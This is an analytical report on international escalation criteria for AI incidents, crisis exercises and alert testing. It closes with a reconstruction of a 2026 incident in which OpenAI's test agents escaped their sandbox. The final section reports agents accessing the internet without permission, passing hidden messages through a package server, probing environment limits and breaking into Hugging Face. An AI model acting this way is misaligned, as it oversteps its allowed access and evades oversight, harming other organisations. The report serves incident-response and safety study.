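An AI authority would have to set its first thresholds by judgement and revise them as minor incidents and near misses accumulated. Minor incidents can show whether the duty officer answers the telephone and how long a disconnection takes, and nuclear agencies use drills for the same purpose. They are weaker evidence of whether a large failure would have the same warning signs as a small one. That uncertainty is a reason to publish each threshold with a review date, so that a guess made in 2026 does not become permanent just because no event has disproved it.

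## Applying escalation criteria to past AI incidents

Regulators who have to set a threshold by judgement can at least test it on past incidents. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, did this for the decision on whether an AI incident needs an international response. They wrote eight criteria, applied them to ten incidents, and then varied the facts to see what would change the outcome. Their longer companion paper, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, gives the full wording of the criteria and the route each incident took. They knew of no earlier study that had tested AI escalation criteria on real incidents.

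### Eight criteria and three outcomes

Gomez and colleagues collected 27 candidate questions from AI law and fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety, and built their criteria from the questions that recurred. An assessor applies the criteria in a fixed order and stops at the first one that settles the case.

Each case has three possible outcomes. It escalates if countries have to coordinate their response. It leads to an alert if other countries or developers would benefit from information or technical help. Otherwise the assessor discards it because it needs no international response, though national authorities may still have a lot to do.

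| Criterion | Question | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a cause? | If not, discard; if unclear, keep the case while investigating |
| 2 | Is the case outside the rules' scope, for example because it is military? | If so, discard |
| 3 | Has a model given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, has someone taken a dangerous model's weights, or is the developer unable to confirm that it can stop its system? | If so, escalate immediately |
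| 4 | Does the case share a cause with other recent incidents? | If so, assess them together |
| 5 | Has harm occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic? | If so, escalate |
| 6 | Has the harm reached other countries, or is it spreading to them? | Escalate, or alert if the spread is reversible and needs no action abroad |
| 7 | Does permanent harm in one country have consequences for others? | If so, escalate |
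| 8 | Did people narrowly avoid severe harm from a failure that could recur elsewhere? | If so, alert; if not, discard |

Criterion 1 is deliberately easy to meet because the cause of an incident is often unknown at first. Marko Grobelnik, Slovenia's digital champion at the European Commission, says that current monitoring of AI incidents has no notion of causality (quoted in Goreja, *Global coordination, clear standards key as AI scales*).

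Criterion 3 comes before any question about harm. In these cases there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single organisation can see both the event and its consequences. A developer may know that a thief has copied its model's weights but cannot see what the thief does with them.

The assessor applies Criterion 4 before judging severity in order to add up the harm from related incidents. The assessor looks back about 30 days for incidents with a shared technical cause, such as the same model, and 60 days for those with a similar use or group of users. The period is 90 days for the same behaviour in different companies' models, since that evidence takes longer to surface.

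Under criterion 7, the assessor judges how much of the damage is permanent. Gomez and colleagues score this as D, from 0 (complete recovery) to 1 (no recovery), and estimate it for four tasks in turn: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and restoring the affected society. If nobody can regain control, D is 1 for the later tasks as well.

The escalation criteria have been applied to the Pravda network, a group of Russian-linked websites. The network publishes about 3.6 million articles a year that are designed to end up in AI training data. Developers can block some of the sites, but new ones appear. No organisation controls all the affected training pipelines. Cleaning the models would mean retraining them across the industry, and public trust may not recover at all.

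The assessor rarely knows D on the first day, so they use the worst value consistent with the first reports. The reasoning comes from environmental economics, where Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping options open is worth some sacrifice when damage may be irreversible and better information is expected. Assuming the worst value is sensible as long as the first response takes little effort, such as a call between duty officers.

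### Results for the ten incidents

Both papers report that five cases escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. The table shows the criterion that decided each case, according to the companion paper.

| Incident | Outcome | Decided by |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored espionage with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | Escalate | Severity (5) |
| Sexualised images made with Grok | Escalate | Harm across borders (6) |
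| Exposed Moltbook database | Alert | Near miss (8) |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Harm across borders (6) |
| AI agent that publicly defamed a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Near miss (8) |
| Alleged ricin plot in India, with no confirmed use of AI | Discard | Cause (1) |
| Israeli military's AI targeting systems | Discard | Scope (2) |
| School shooting in Canada by a ChatGPT user | Discard | Cause (1) |
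| Influence campaign by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Severity of the group (5) |
| Poisoning of AI training data, part of the same campaign | Escalate | Severity (5) |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which investigators could trace what the AI had done. They worked less well for harm that accumulates from many small cases and for near misses.

### The Grok images

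In January 2026, thousands of users of the social network X used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Some of the victims were children. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 such images an hour, and users spread them publicly on X. Nobody organised the users, so there was no single event or culprit to report.

Grok had clearly made the images, and the case met none of the conditions for immediate escalation. At criterion 4, Gomez and colleagues grouped the images because they came from the same capability and pattern of use. A single image would have scored 2 or 3 on the five-level severity scale, where level 4 is "severe".

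Even taken together, the images reached only level 3 in the companion paper. The scale's higher levels depend on tangible outcomes such as deaths and financial loss, and it has no good measure for humiliation or distress. The images scored 3 in several categories, but the scale doesn't let assessors add scores across categories. It also doesn't account for who the victims are. The research group AI Forensics found that nearly 10% of the content it recovered depicted minors in sexual activities, but this did not change the score.

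The case escalated at criterion 6 because regulators in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations. Criterion 7 would also have escalated it, since nobody can recall images that have spread online. Grouping was still essential because it combined thousands of apparently minor local cases into one international case.

### The Moltbook database

Also in January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz got into the database of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They found about 35,000 email addresses, thousands of private messages and 1.5 million authentication tokens. An intruder could have used the tokens to impersonate agents, some of which had permission to use financial instruments. Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing from Wiz.

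The case barely qualified as an AI incident, because the weakness was an ordinary security flaw on a platform that AI agents happened to use. The actual harm scored 2 or 3, nothing was spreading, and the case passed criteria 4 to 7 without escalating. At criterion 8, Gomez and colleagues judged that the harm could have reached level 4 or 5 if criminals had found the flaw first, and that other platforms for agents might have similar flaws. The case therefore led to an alert, which would let those platforms check their own databases.

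They then varied the facts of the case. It would have escalated if Moltbook had had more users and its agents had had wider permissions, or if thieves had used the tokens to move money.

Only Moltbook's access logs could show whether someone else had entered the database before Wiz, so an assessor without them has to rely on the platform's account. If someone else had entered first, the incident was not a near miss and might have belonged with the second variation.

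### Four causes of missed cases

Gomez and colleagues compared their criteria with the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 and identified four reasons why rules like these miss incidents.

**Requiring confirmed harm.** Most reporting duties in both laws begin only after someone has been harmed. The developer often notices the danger before anyone else but is the last to learn of the harm. Criterion 3 avoids this problem only for the three kinds of event it lists. In the Canadian case, OpenAI had closed the user's account for violent activity but did not alert the police, because the activity did not meet its internal threshold for imminent risk. Gomez and colleagues use the case to argue for earlier triggers, yet it falls outside their own criteria because the AI might have helped detect the danger but had not caused it.

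**Judging incidents separately.** An assessor who looked at each Grok image separately would never find a severe incident. The EU's rules for financial companies already require them to combine technical incidents from the past six months that have the same root cause. The shorter periods in criterion 4 could split a slow campaign across several periods. Analysts linked some of the Russian incidents months or years after they occurred, and the criteria provide no way to reopen a period that has expired. The criteria also group incidents by shared model, behaviour or use, but the link between the Russian incidents was a shared adversary.

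Some escalation thresholds are hard to measure in time. A developer can't easily tell from its own data whether its model has infringed fundamental rights under EU law. California's threshold for a catastrophic risk is measurable, but so high that a breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall far below it. Here too, Gomez and colleagues prefer the financial rules, which combine several moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses.

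**Treating continuing harm as a single event.** Psychological harm from chatbots has no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. Some of them would presumably have been ill anyway, so the figure does not measure harm caused by ChatGPT. But any harm it does cause occurs in many countries every week, so criterion 6 is always met. An assessor could keep the case escalated permanently, which would make escalation meaningless, or close it and risk missing a later increase in harm.

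Better criteria would help only if people also agreed on what to count and the assessor had the data. Three of the four incidents in the Russian campaign left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems, so even perfect data-sharing among developers would not have revealed the campaign. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors pieced it together.

### Watching for abnormal change

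For continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues recommend escalating when the rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. Banks treat fraud similarly. They expect some losses every month and escalate when the losses exceed an agreed tolerance.

Developers would have to agree on categories and then measure them continuously before they could set tolerances. Their figures are not currently comparable, because OpenAI counts users who show signs of a crisis while Anthropic counts conversations. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, Anthropic found that fewer than 1 in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It also found that moderate and severe cases had become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, which is the kind of change the monitoring is meant to detect.

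An invented example shows how a tolerance might work. Suppose that a developer checks a random sample of a million users each week and that 0.07% normally show signs of a crisis. It should find about 700 cases. If the cases are independent, the standard deviation from chance alone is about

√700 ≈ 26

With a tolerance of three standard deviations, the developer would start an inquiry at about 780 cases, a rise of 11%. In practice, the tolerance would probably have to be wider, since some rises are predictable. Grobelnik says in Goreja's article that AI incidents spike before elections. A developer that improves its detection software will also find more cases, even if its users have not changed.

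The choice of baseline matters as much as the tolerance. If the developer compares each week only with the previous one, a steady rise of 2% a week will never start an inquiry, although the number of cases will grow to 2.8 times its original level within a year:

1.02^52 ≈ 2.8

Escalation criteria should also compare each week's rate of harm with a fixed baseline. Developers should not set that baseline alone, because a company with a high rate of harm could then cause the most harm before anyone investigated.

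A baseline also doesn't show whether the existing level of harm is tolerable. Gomez and Machado want "acceptable baselines" for continuing harms, including deepfakes made without the subject's consent. The word "acceptable" is unfortunate, since no rate of sexualised images of children is acceptable. A baseline can help officials decide when to call other countries, but the developer's duty to remove illegal images should not depend on it.

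The companion paper proposes a more technical form of the same idea for groups of AI agents. Two pricing agents may change prices together because they follow the same market data. They may also begin to react to each other, and then their behaviour can persist after the data change. Analysts could look for this by measuring how much one agent's past actions help predict another's next action (transfer entropy). If this rises relative to the overall correlation between the agents, they may be starting to coordinate. Detecting this before prices rise would be useful, but would require data from both agents' operators.

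### Where the rules and the results disagree

Gomez and colleagues designed the criteria, chose the incidents and did the scoring. That is a reasonable way to find gaps in a draft, and many of the gaps they report are in their own criteria. But it also allows the designers to fill in what they meant when the written rule is unclear. In half of the cases, the outcome depends on how one reads the rules:

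- **The Grok images and psychological harm from chatbots.** The shorter paper says that a case escalates if it reaches level 4 and crosses borders, and leads to an alert if it crosses borders without reaching that level. It also says that neither case reached level 4 in any single category. By that rule, both should be alerts, which would change the count to three escalations, four alerts and three discards. The companion paper's flowchart escalates any confirmed harm in two countries, which fits the published results.
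- **The military targeting systems.** The companion paper says that the criteria exclude no domain, but it discards this case as military. Without the exclusion, what Gomez and colleagues consider the most severe incident of the ten would probably have escalated.
- **The defamatory agent.** Criterion 8 is for harm that people narrowly avoided. The agent did publish its attack, and the alert rests on what might happen if many agents did the same.
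- **The ricin plot.** Nobody had established whether the suspects used AI. Criterion 1 tells the assessor to keep such a case open while investigating, but the published outcome is a discard.

The papers also differ on why the espionage case qualified for escalation. In the shorter paper, it triggered immediate escalation, while in the companion paper it met none of the conditions for immediate escalation and was escalated because of its severity. The case is escalated either way, but in a real emergency the second route would take longer because someone would first have to assess the damage.

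The flowchart's rule on harm in two countries has no minimum severity. Read literally, it would require a coordinated international response to a chatbot that gave tourists in France and Belgium the wrong train times. None of the ten cases would have revealed this problem, because Gomez and colleagues chose incidents from high-risk fields and included no trivial ones. The variations they list make the facts worse or the AI's role clearer, so they also do little to test whether the criteria exclude harmless incidents.

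For these reasons, the results can't provide an error rate. Nobody has established which of the ten cases should have escalated, so there is no answer key. The sample is also small, and two of the ten cases overlap. Even if the cases had been a random sample and every outcome correct, the calculation used earlier for flood triggers shows that a true error rate of 26% would still be plausible:

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

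### What blind scoring would add

A stronger test would use assessors who had not designed the criteria. Each would receive the same case files, containing only what was known at a given time, and score them without knowing how the cases ended or how the other assessors had scored them. An assessor who knows that a school shooting followed a warning will find it hard to judge that warning fairly.

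Such a test would first show whether different people reach the same outcome. Gomez and colleagues expect disagreement in places, particularly over whether recovery is feasible, since a rich country may think it can afford repairs that a poor one cannot. Simple agreement can be misleading when most cases are harmless. Suppose that two assessors score 100 cases, each escalates 20, and they agree on 84. If they had escalated cases at random, they would still have agreed on about 68, because 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, gives the share of the remaining agreement that they achieved:

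(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

In this example, they would have escalated only 12 of the same incidents, and each would have escalated 8 that the other would not. Despite an agreement rate of 84%, a country could not rely on its neighbour to escalate the same incidents.

Agreement among the assessors does not prove that they are right, because they could all be following the same bad rule. A separate panel with access to the full facts could decide in hindsight whether international help would have made a difference. If the panel disagrees, the organisers should report that instead of forcing an answer.

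Estimating the false-alarm rate would require many harmless cases. Even if the assessors escalated none of 100 harmless cases, their false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%. At that rate, a service that received 10,000 harmless reports a year could make up to about 300 needless escalations.

Assessors should also receive the files in stages, for example with what officials knew after a day, a week and a month. If an assessor reaches the right outcome only after a month, it may be too late to intervene. The published results give a route for each incident but no date by which someone could have followed it.

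The hardest part would be assembling the files. Gomez and colleagues found gaps in the data for nearly all of their incidents, most often because developers held the missing records and had no legal duty to share them. Blind scoring based only on press reports would not show how well people apply the criteria when they have fuller records. A regulator that can demand logs and internal safety assessments could run a more realistic test, in confidence if necessary, and publish only the scores.

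## Exercises that test the move from warning to action

Scoring old cases shows how well people apply a rule when they have time to think. An exercise can add deadlines, colleagues who disagree, and phone calls that someone has to answer.

In a discussion exercise, often called a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented emergency. They may discover that two ministries each think the other is in charge, but nobody has to carry out a decision. A strategic game gives players conflicting aims and lets their moves change the situation for everyone else, so it can show how a rival might undermine a plan. A communication drill sends test messages through the channels staff would use in a real emergency. It measures whether someone replies and how quickly, but not whether they have good judgement. In a full-scale exercise, many organisations do their real jobs at the same time, including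 work in the field. This is the best way to test whether the parts of a response work together, but it is too expensive to do often.

Most of the published AI exercises are discussion exercises or strategic games.

### A cyberattack with no known attacker

Robot Insurgency, part of RAND's "Day After AGI" series, comes closest among published AI exercises to testing action on an uncertain warning. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs, which began in spring 2025. The 50 players were 17 current or former US officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They took the roles of senior members of the National Security Council and advised the President on how to respond.

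In the first turn, the players learn that a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players receive confirmation that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories, for unknown reasons.

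The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation, so a wrong guess in the first week could make it much harder to respond correctly the following week.

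Players therefore looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was behind the attack. They suggested strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. This supports the idea that the first measure should suit any likely cause. But isolating a data centre does not fully fit the "no-regret" description, because its customers would lose service even if the attack had come from somewhere else.

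Players also doubted that the government could carry out some of the measures they wanted. All four groups wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but they didn't know which ones those were or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Many of the robots might be imports, so officials would have to reach foreign manufacturers too. Players in one group pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the telecommunications they needed to organise a response. All the groups wanted a back channel to China, set up before any crisis.

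These findings are mostly about decisions and show little about how a warning gets to the people who must make them. The players were already in a meeting and ready to listen when an expert briefed them at the start of each turn and answered their questions, so nobody had to find a duty officer or persuade a sceptical minister to come.

The groups also differed considerably. The fourth consisted entirely of current or former officials, while the third had one official among its 12 players. Smith and colleagues changed the scenario slightly between runs too. In future runs, they may give players a prepared response plan or a way to attribute the attack quickly. Comparing those runs with the originals would give better evidence of how much these resources help than asking players what they wish they had.

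### Other AI exercises

Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. The published reports mainly list what players thought they would need. For example, RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws such recommendations from 26 games.

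In the Two Moonshots scenario, China announces a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within a year, while an American company claims to have done so already. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who believed that the first country to achieve AGI would gain an advantage wanted aggressive action that bypassed normal procedures. People given the same facts can therefore disagree about how much time there is to intervene.

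RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games in which China exploits American anger about AI and then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to determine who was responsible soon enough for the answer to be useful. They also found that state and local officials might face the attacks first, without clear communication with federal agencies. A warning might then have to pass through several levels of government before it reached anyone who could see the whole campaign.

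*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises whose 119 participants made early warning their top priority. The scenario probably influenced this choice, because the players were dealing with a pandemic that began when an AI-generated virus escaped by accident and was noticed too late.

In three exercises, senior European officials had trouble deciding whether they were in a crisis. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila ran the exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 people in each. Participants played cabinet members of a country whose government had funded FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable model with few safeguards became available for anyone to download. RAND reports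 that, without agreed thresholds for escalation, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks.

The government's investment in FlowGPT made the decision harder, because acting against the developer meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. A minister who has publicly backed a company may be a poor choice as the final recipient of warnings about it.

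In June 2024, the first exercise in an American series brought more than 50 specialists from the US government, foreign governments and companies to Microsoft's offices in Virginia for a four-hour simulation of an AI security incident. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that they examined how governments and companies could share information about threats, but the organisers did not disclose the scenario. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise and says that lessons from both would go into a playbook for sharing information. The exercises come fairly close to testing the move from warning to action, but CISA's description gives no response times or error rates.

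*AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), describes a full-day workshop that CIGI held with Canada's Privy Council Office in the spring of 2025. Participants explored possible futures and their security implications, which is more useful for forecasting than for rehearsing a response.

AI companies run exercises too. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, citing Axios, says that Anthropic, OpenAI and others have privately worked through scenarios in which a rogue AI damages critical infrastructure. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios but said that it did not regard them as inevitable. Unless the companies share the results, governments can't tell whether the responses rehearsed included alerting the authorities.

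Intelligence Rising is the best-known strategic game about AI. Players represent governments, including China's, and developers such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. The game began as a free-form exercise in 2018 and was given stricter rules in 2019. Its three lead facilitators later drew lessons from 43 runs between September 2020 and July 2024, and an independent party elicited their views through a structured process. They found that races between players were destabilising, that international agreements emerged but did not always hold, and that an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. These findings rest on the facilitators' experience rather than a controlled comparison. The game is better suited to studying why a rival might ignore a warning than to testing whether the rival's duty officer would answer within 15 minutes.

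No published AI exercise has tested a handoff between an international warning body and a separate responder. No international monitoring body exists yet to send such warnings. Bollinger and colleagues, who propose one, acknowledge that their detection frameworks have not been validated against real incidents. They call for tests of detection methods, but a successful test would not show whether anyone would act on the result.

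### Players and governments

These exercises can't predict what a real government would do, and Girven describes their purpose as preparedness rather than prediction. A player who recommends shutting down a profitable AI model does not lose an election, face a lawsuit or answer calls from hospitals that relied on it. Israel's leaders, by contrast, had to weigh real consequences in 1973.

Players in an exercise also know that something is about to go wrong, whereas a real duty officer sees mostly false alarms and has good reason to expect another. Exercises therefore tend to overstate how seriously people would take the first alert.

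Rivals are especially hard to represent. When American players discuss how China would respond to a request for help, they rely on an American idea of China. The starting assumptions can also largely determine the outcome. In one session of another AI strategy game, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and the human side won easily by pausing development. In another session, the unusually competent and worried government was China's, which had less influence over the other countries, and the AI side won easily. Neither result is much evidence about which government will be competent.

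Repeating a scenario doesn't solve these problems. If 50 groups all choose to call Beijing, the organisers learn that people like their players favour that option in that scenario, but not whether Beijing would answer. A communication drill could test that directly, if both governments agreed to it.

### How nuclear agencies rehearse

The IAEA tests the parts of its emergency system separately and together, in a series called ConvEx, short for "convention exercises". At the first level, it checks whether countries' contact points receive notifications and reply. The second level covers specific tasks, such as requesting and providing assistance. The third is a full-scale response to a simulated accident.

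The second level can involve real fieldwork. The IAEA reports that 62 countries and international organisations took part in the ConvEx-2c exercise on 3 October 2023, with Romania as the "accident state". Teams from the agency and eight countries answered simulated requests for help after an imaginary release of radioactive material at the Cernavodă nuclear plant. According to the IAEA, they measured radiation from the air and from cars. The exercise tests whether foreign teams can work together once they arrive, but it can't show how many countries would refuse to help in a real accident, because those taking part had volunteered.

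The latest full-scale exercise, ConvEx-3, took place at the same plant on 24 and 25 June 2025. It lasted 36 hours and involved more than 75 countries and 10 international organisations, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025). World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Romania hosting nuclear emergency exercise* (2025) reports that participants had to make decisions, exchange messages and coordinate in real time under the notification and assistance treaties.

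Countries far from the accident also had work to do. VATESI, Lithuania's nuclear safety inspectorate, analysed the course of events and prepared information for other participants. The NEA, the OECD's nuclear agency, was responsible for collecting and reporting the protective measures that other countries adopted. Someone would need to do this in an AI emergency too, since one government might block a model while its neighbour told hospitals to keep using it. The IAEA also expanded its social media simulator, so officials had to deal with public reactions during the exercise.

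The published lessons are general. JOIFF's *International Nuclear Emergency Drill Evaluates Global Response to Simulated Reactor Crisis* (2025) says the exercise showed the importance of timely data exchange, precise assessment and effective communication with the public. The IAEA announced a successful conclusion on the day the exercise ended, before reviewing participants' feedback. It planned to discuss the lessons at a technical meeting and use them at a conference in Riyadh that December. The announcements give the number of participants but not how many messages went unanswered.

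Countries also had months of notice, since registration closed in March. That is reasonable for an exercise of this size, but staff who know the date will be at their desks. Smaller drills without notice would better test whether anyone would be there on an ordinary Sunday night.

### A test programme for AI alerts

The following programme combines the ConvEx levels with the gaps found in the AI exercises, and tests the handoff specification set out earlier. No government or AI company has adopted it.

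A safety institute or a group of outside analysts would send the alerts, and a regulator's duty officer would receive them. The organisers would run a harmless AI agent on isolated servers, so that the duty officer could order a cloud provider to cut off a real system. The exercise could start in one country and later add a sender or a server abroad.

| Test | What the organisers do | What should happen |
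|---|---|---|
| Unannounced message | Send an alert at night or on a holiday | A person replies within minutes |
| Ambiguous evidence | Send logs that fit a rogue agent, a human intruder or a software fault | The officer orders a reversible measure that suits all three and asks for the missing evidence |
| False alarm | Report an agent that is doing an odd but authorised task | Analysts check it, leave it running and tell the sender why |
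| Unavailable recipient | Tell the duty officer not to answer | The alert reaches the deputy, who has the authority to act |
| Disputed attribution | Have the developer and the analysts blame different causes | An agreed temporary restriction stays in place while they investigate |
| Refusal to act | Have the recipient or a foreign government reject the request | The sender appeals in time, or uses measures within its own territory if no appeal exists |
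| Stand-down | Report that the danger is over while one copy of the agent is still running | An independent check finds the copy before anyone restores access |

Some of these tests already have close equivalents in corporate planning. In *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Hurley mentions one exercise leader who may tell players that their chief information officer is stuck in a lift. The security researcher Brian Donohue told Hurley that without a clear plan, companies more or less end up just playing a role-playing game about information security. Hurley also cites advice to set the criteria for success beforehand, including response times and the proper escalation path.

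Participants could mistake a test message for a real one. On 9 November 1979, a recorded scenario of a missile attack accidentally went out beyond the headquarters of North American air defence, and American fighters took off in response. Built-in checks exposed the mistake in under six minutes, according to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*. The article warns that AI tools could make such errors easier. One tool might summarise an invented event, another might turn the summary into a briefing, and a third might use the briefing to recommend action. If the exercise label disappears along the way, an officer could mistake three consistent reports for independent confirmation.

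Every test message should carry a label that software preserves when it copies or summarises the text, and any special permissions should expire when the exercise ends. A small control team should be able to stop the test immediately if a real incident occurs. The label makes the test less realistic because staff will know it is a drill when they open the message, but they still won't know when it will arrive or whether the reported danger is one of the exercise's false alarms. This loss of realism is well worth accepting for alerts between rival states.

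### Measuring the results

The organisers should fix the deadlines and the correct responses before the test, and people from outside the participating organisations should do the scoring. Six measures cover most of the process:

- **Time to acknowledgement:** from sending the alert to a reply from a person. An automatic receipt does not count.
- **Time to decision:** from sending the alert to a decision with reasons, including a decision to do nothing.
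- **Time to protection:** from sending the alert to proof that the restriction works.
- **Share of real alerts acted on:** alerts about simulated dangers that led to an adequate measure in time, divided by all such alerts.
- **Share of false alerts wrongly acted on:** false alerts that led to a disruptive measure, divided by all false alerts. Preserving logs or opening an inquiry does not count as disruptive.
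- **Share of faults corrected:** faults that a repeat test shows to be fixed by the next exercise, divided by all faults found in the last one. A promise to fix something does not count.

Average response times can hide the worst failures. If nine alerts get a reply within five minutes and the tenth gets none, the median is still five minutes or less. The organisers should also report the slowest reply and count any missing reply as a failure.

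The share of real alerts acted on in time and the share of false alerts acted on are only useful together, because a duty officer can get a perfect score on the first by shutting down every system and on the second by ignoring every alert. If an officer receives 12 real and 18 false alerts in a year of tests, acts on 9 of the real ones in time and wrongly shuts down 2 systems, the shares are 75% for real alerts and 11% for false ones. Of the 11 shutdowns, 9 (82%) were justified.

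In practice, a much larger share of alerts would be false. In the earlier example of a monitoring service, 9 of about 109 alerts were real. With the same skill, the officer would correctly shut down about 7 systems and wrongly shut down about 11:

- Real alerts acted on: 9 × 0.75 = 6.75
- False alerts wrongly acted on: 99.9 × 2/18 = 11.1
- Share of shutdowns that were justified: 6.75 / 17.85 = 38%

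The officer's skill is the same in both calculations. An exercise with a high proportion of real dangers makes the system look more reliable than it would be in ordinary use, so the organisers should recalculate the results for a realistic mix of real dangers and false alarms.

The number of tests matters too. Suppose a regulator wants to be reasonably sure that fewer than 5% of urgent messages go unanswered. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of getting n replies in a row would be 0.95^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. A regulator could send 59 short test messages in a year, a little more than one a week. Collecting the same evidence from full-scale exercises, with one every three years and one message in each, would take 177 years. Short drills are therefore better for measuring how reliable each link is, but full-scale exercises are still the better way to find out whether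 organisations can work together.

The same tests could compare a joined organisation with two separate ones. The organisers could randomly assign similar teams to each design, give them the same alerts and measure their delays and errors. This would replace some of the invented numbers in the earlier cost comparison with measured ones, including how long the handoff takes and how many false alarms a second organisation catches.

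## How detection and response worked in the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a group of outside investigators have all published accounts, so readers can trace how and when warnings passed between the people involved. Other incidents that year are much less well documented.

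### Signs at OpenAI before the attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, its staff saw signs of trouble three times before the agents reached Hugging Face.

In late May, an internal team noticed an agent leaving messages for other agents on a server meant to supply software packages. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission.

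On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the package server to leave messages for each other and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity made the server unavailable. The next day, responders discovered that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July, they reported the weakness to JFrog, which makes the server's software. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again shortly after midnight (UTC) on 8 July.

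The alert of 27 June came 14 days before the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's internal systems, at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, which left a long intervention window. The responders correctly identified the source of the activity but wrongly decided not to pause the test. Hacking probably looked normal to them in a test of hacking ability. Pausing the test would have inconvenienced some researchers and no customers, so under the cost-loss model even a small probability of real danger would have justified a pause.

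On 5 July, responders repaired the server but left the models that had attacked it in use, which is roughly what Gruetzemacher means by containment without neutralisation. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered, although on-call staff at the same company had identified the board eight days earlier and another of its teams had seen it in use in May.

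OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes two further signs that the company found later. The first was that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. The second was that the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the attack were mostly ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. There were 198 such tasks among the 898 in ExploitGym, and they made up 93% of those discussed. Both patterns are easier to recognise afterwards, but regularly measuring the first would have been the kind of monitoring for abnormal change that Gomez and colleagues recommend.

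### A weekend at Hugging Face

Accounts differ on when the attack began. Hugging Face's reconstruction starts on 9 July, when the agents were setting up a base on other companies' services. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face itself to 11 July. The later date is fairer for judging how quickly Hugging Face detected the attack, because its staff could have noticed little before then.

About two thirds of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions in the Hugging Face intrusion took place on Saturday 11 and Sunday 12 July, according to daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Several of the company's security tools produced alerts, but nobody raised them to the right severity or connected them in time. The security team cut network access on Monday, and the last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC, nearly 58 hours after the first extraction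 of internal data.

Those 58 hours can't be divided between detection and response, because Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its public notice of 16 July, says only that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The notice adds that a severe alert will now page a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover was part of the problem. Thousands of failed attempts had also hidden the path that worked, according to Hugging Face engineers quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*.

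Something other than the defenders' response may have helped end the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that many of the agents' runs had stopped early on 12 July, but could not establish why. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI.

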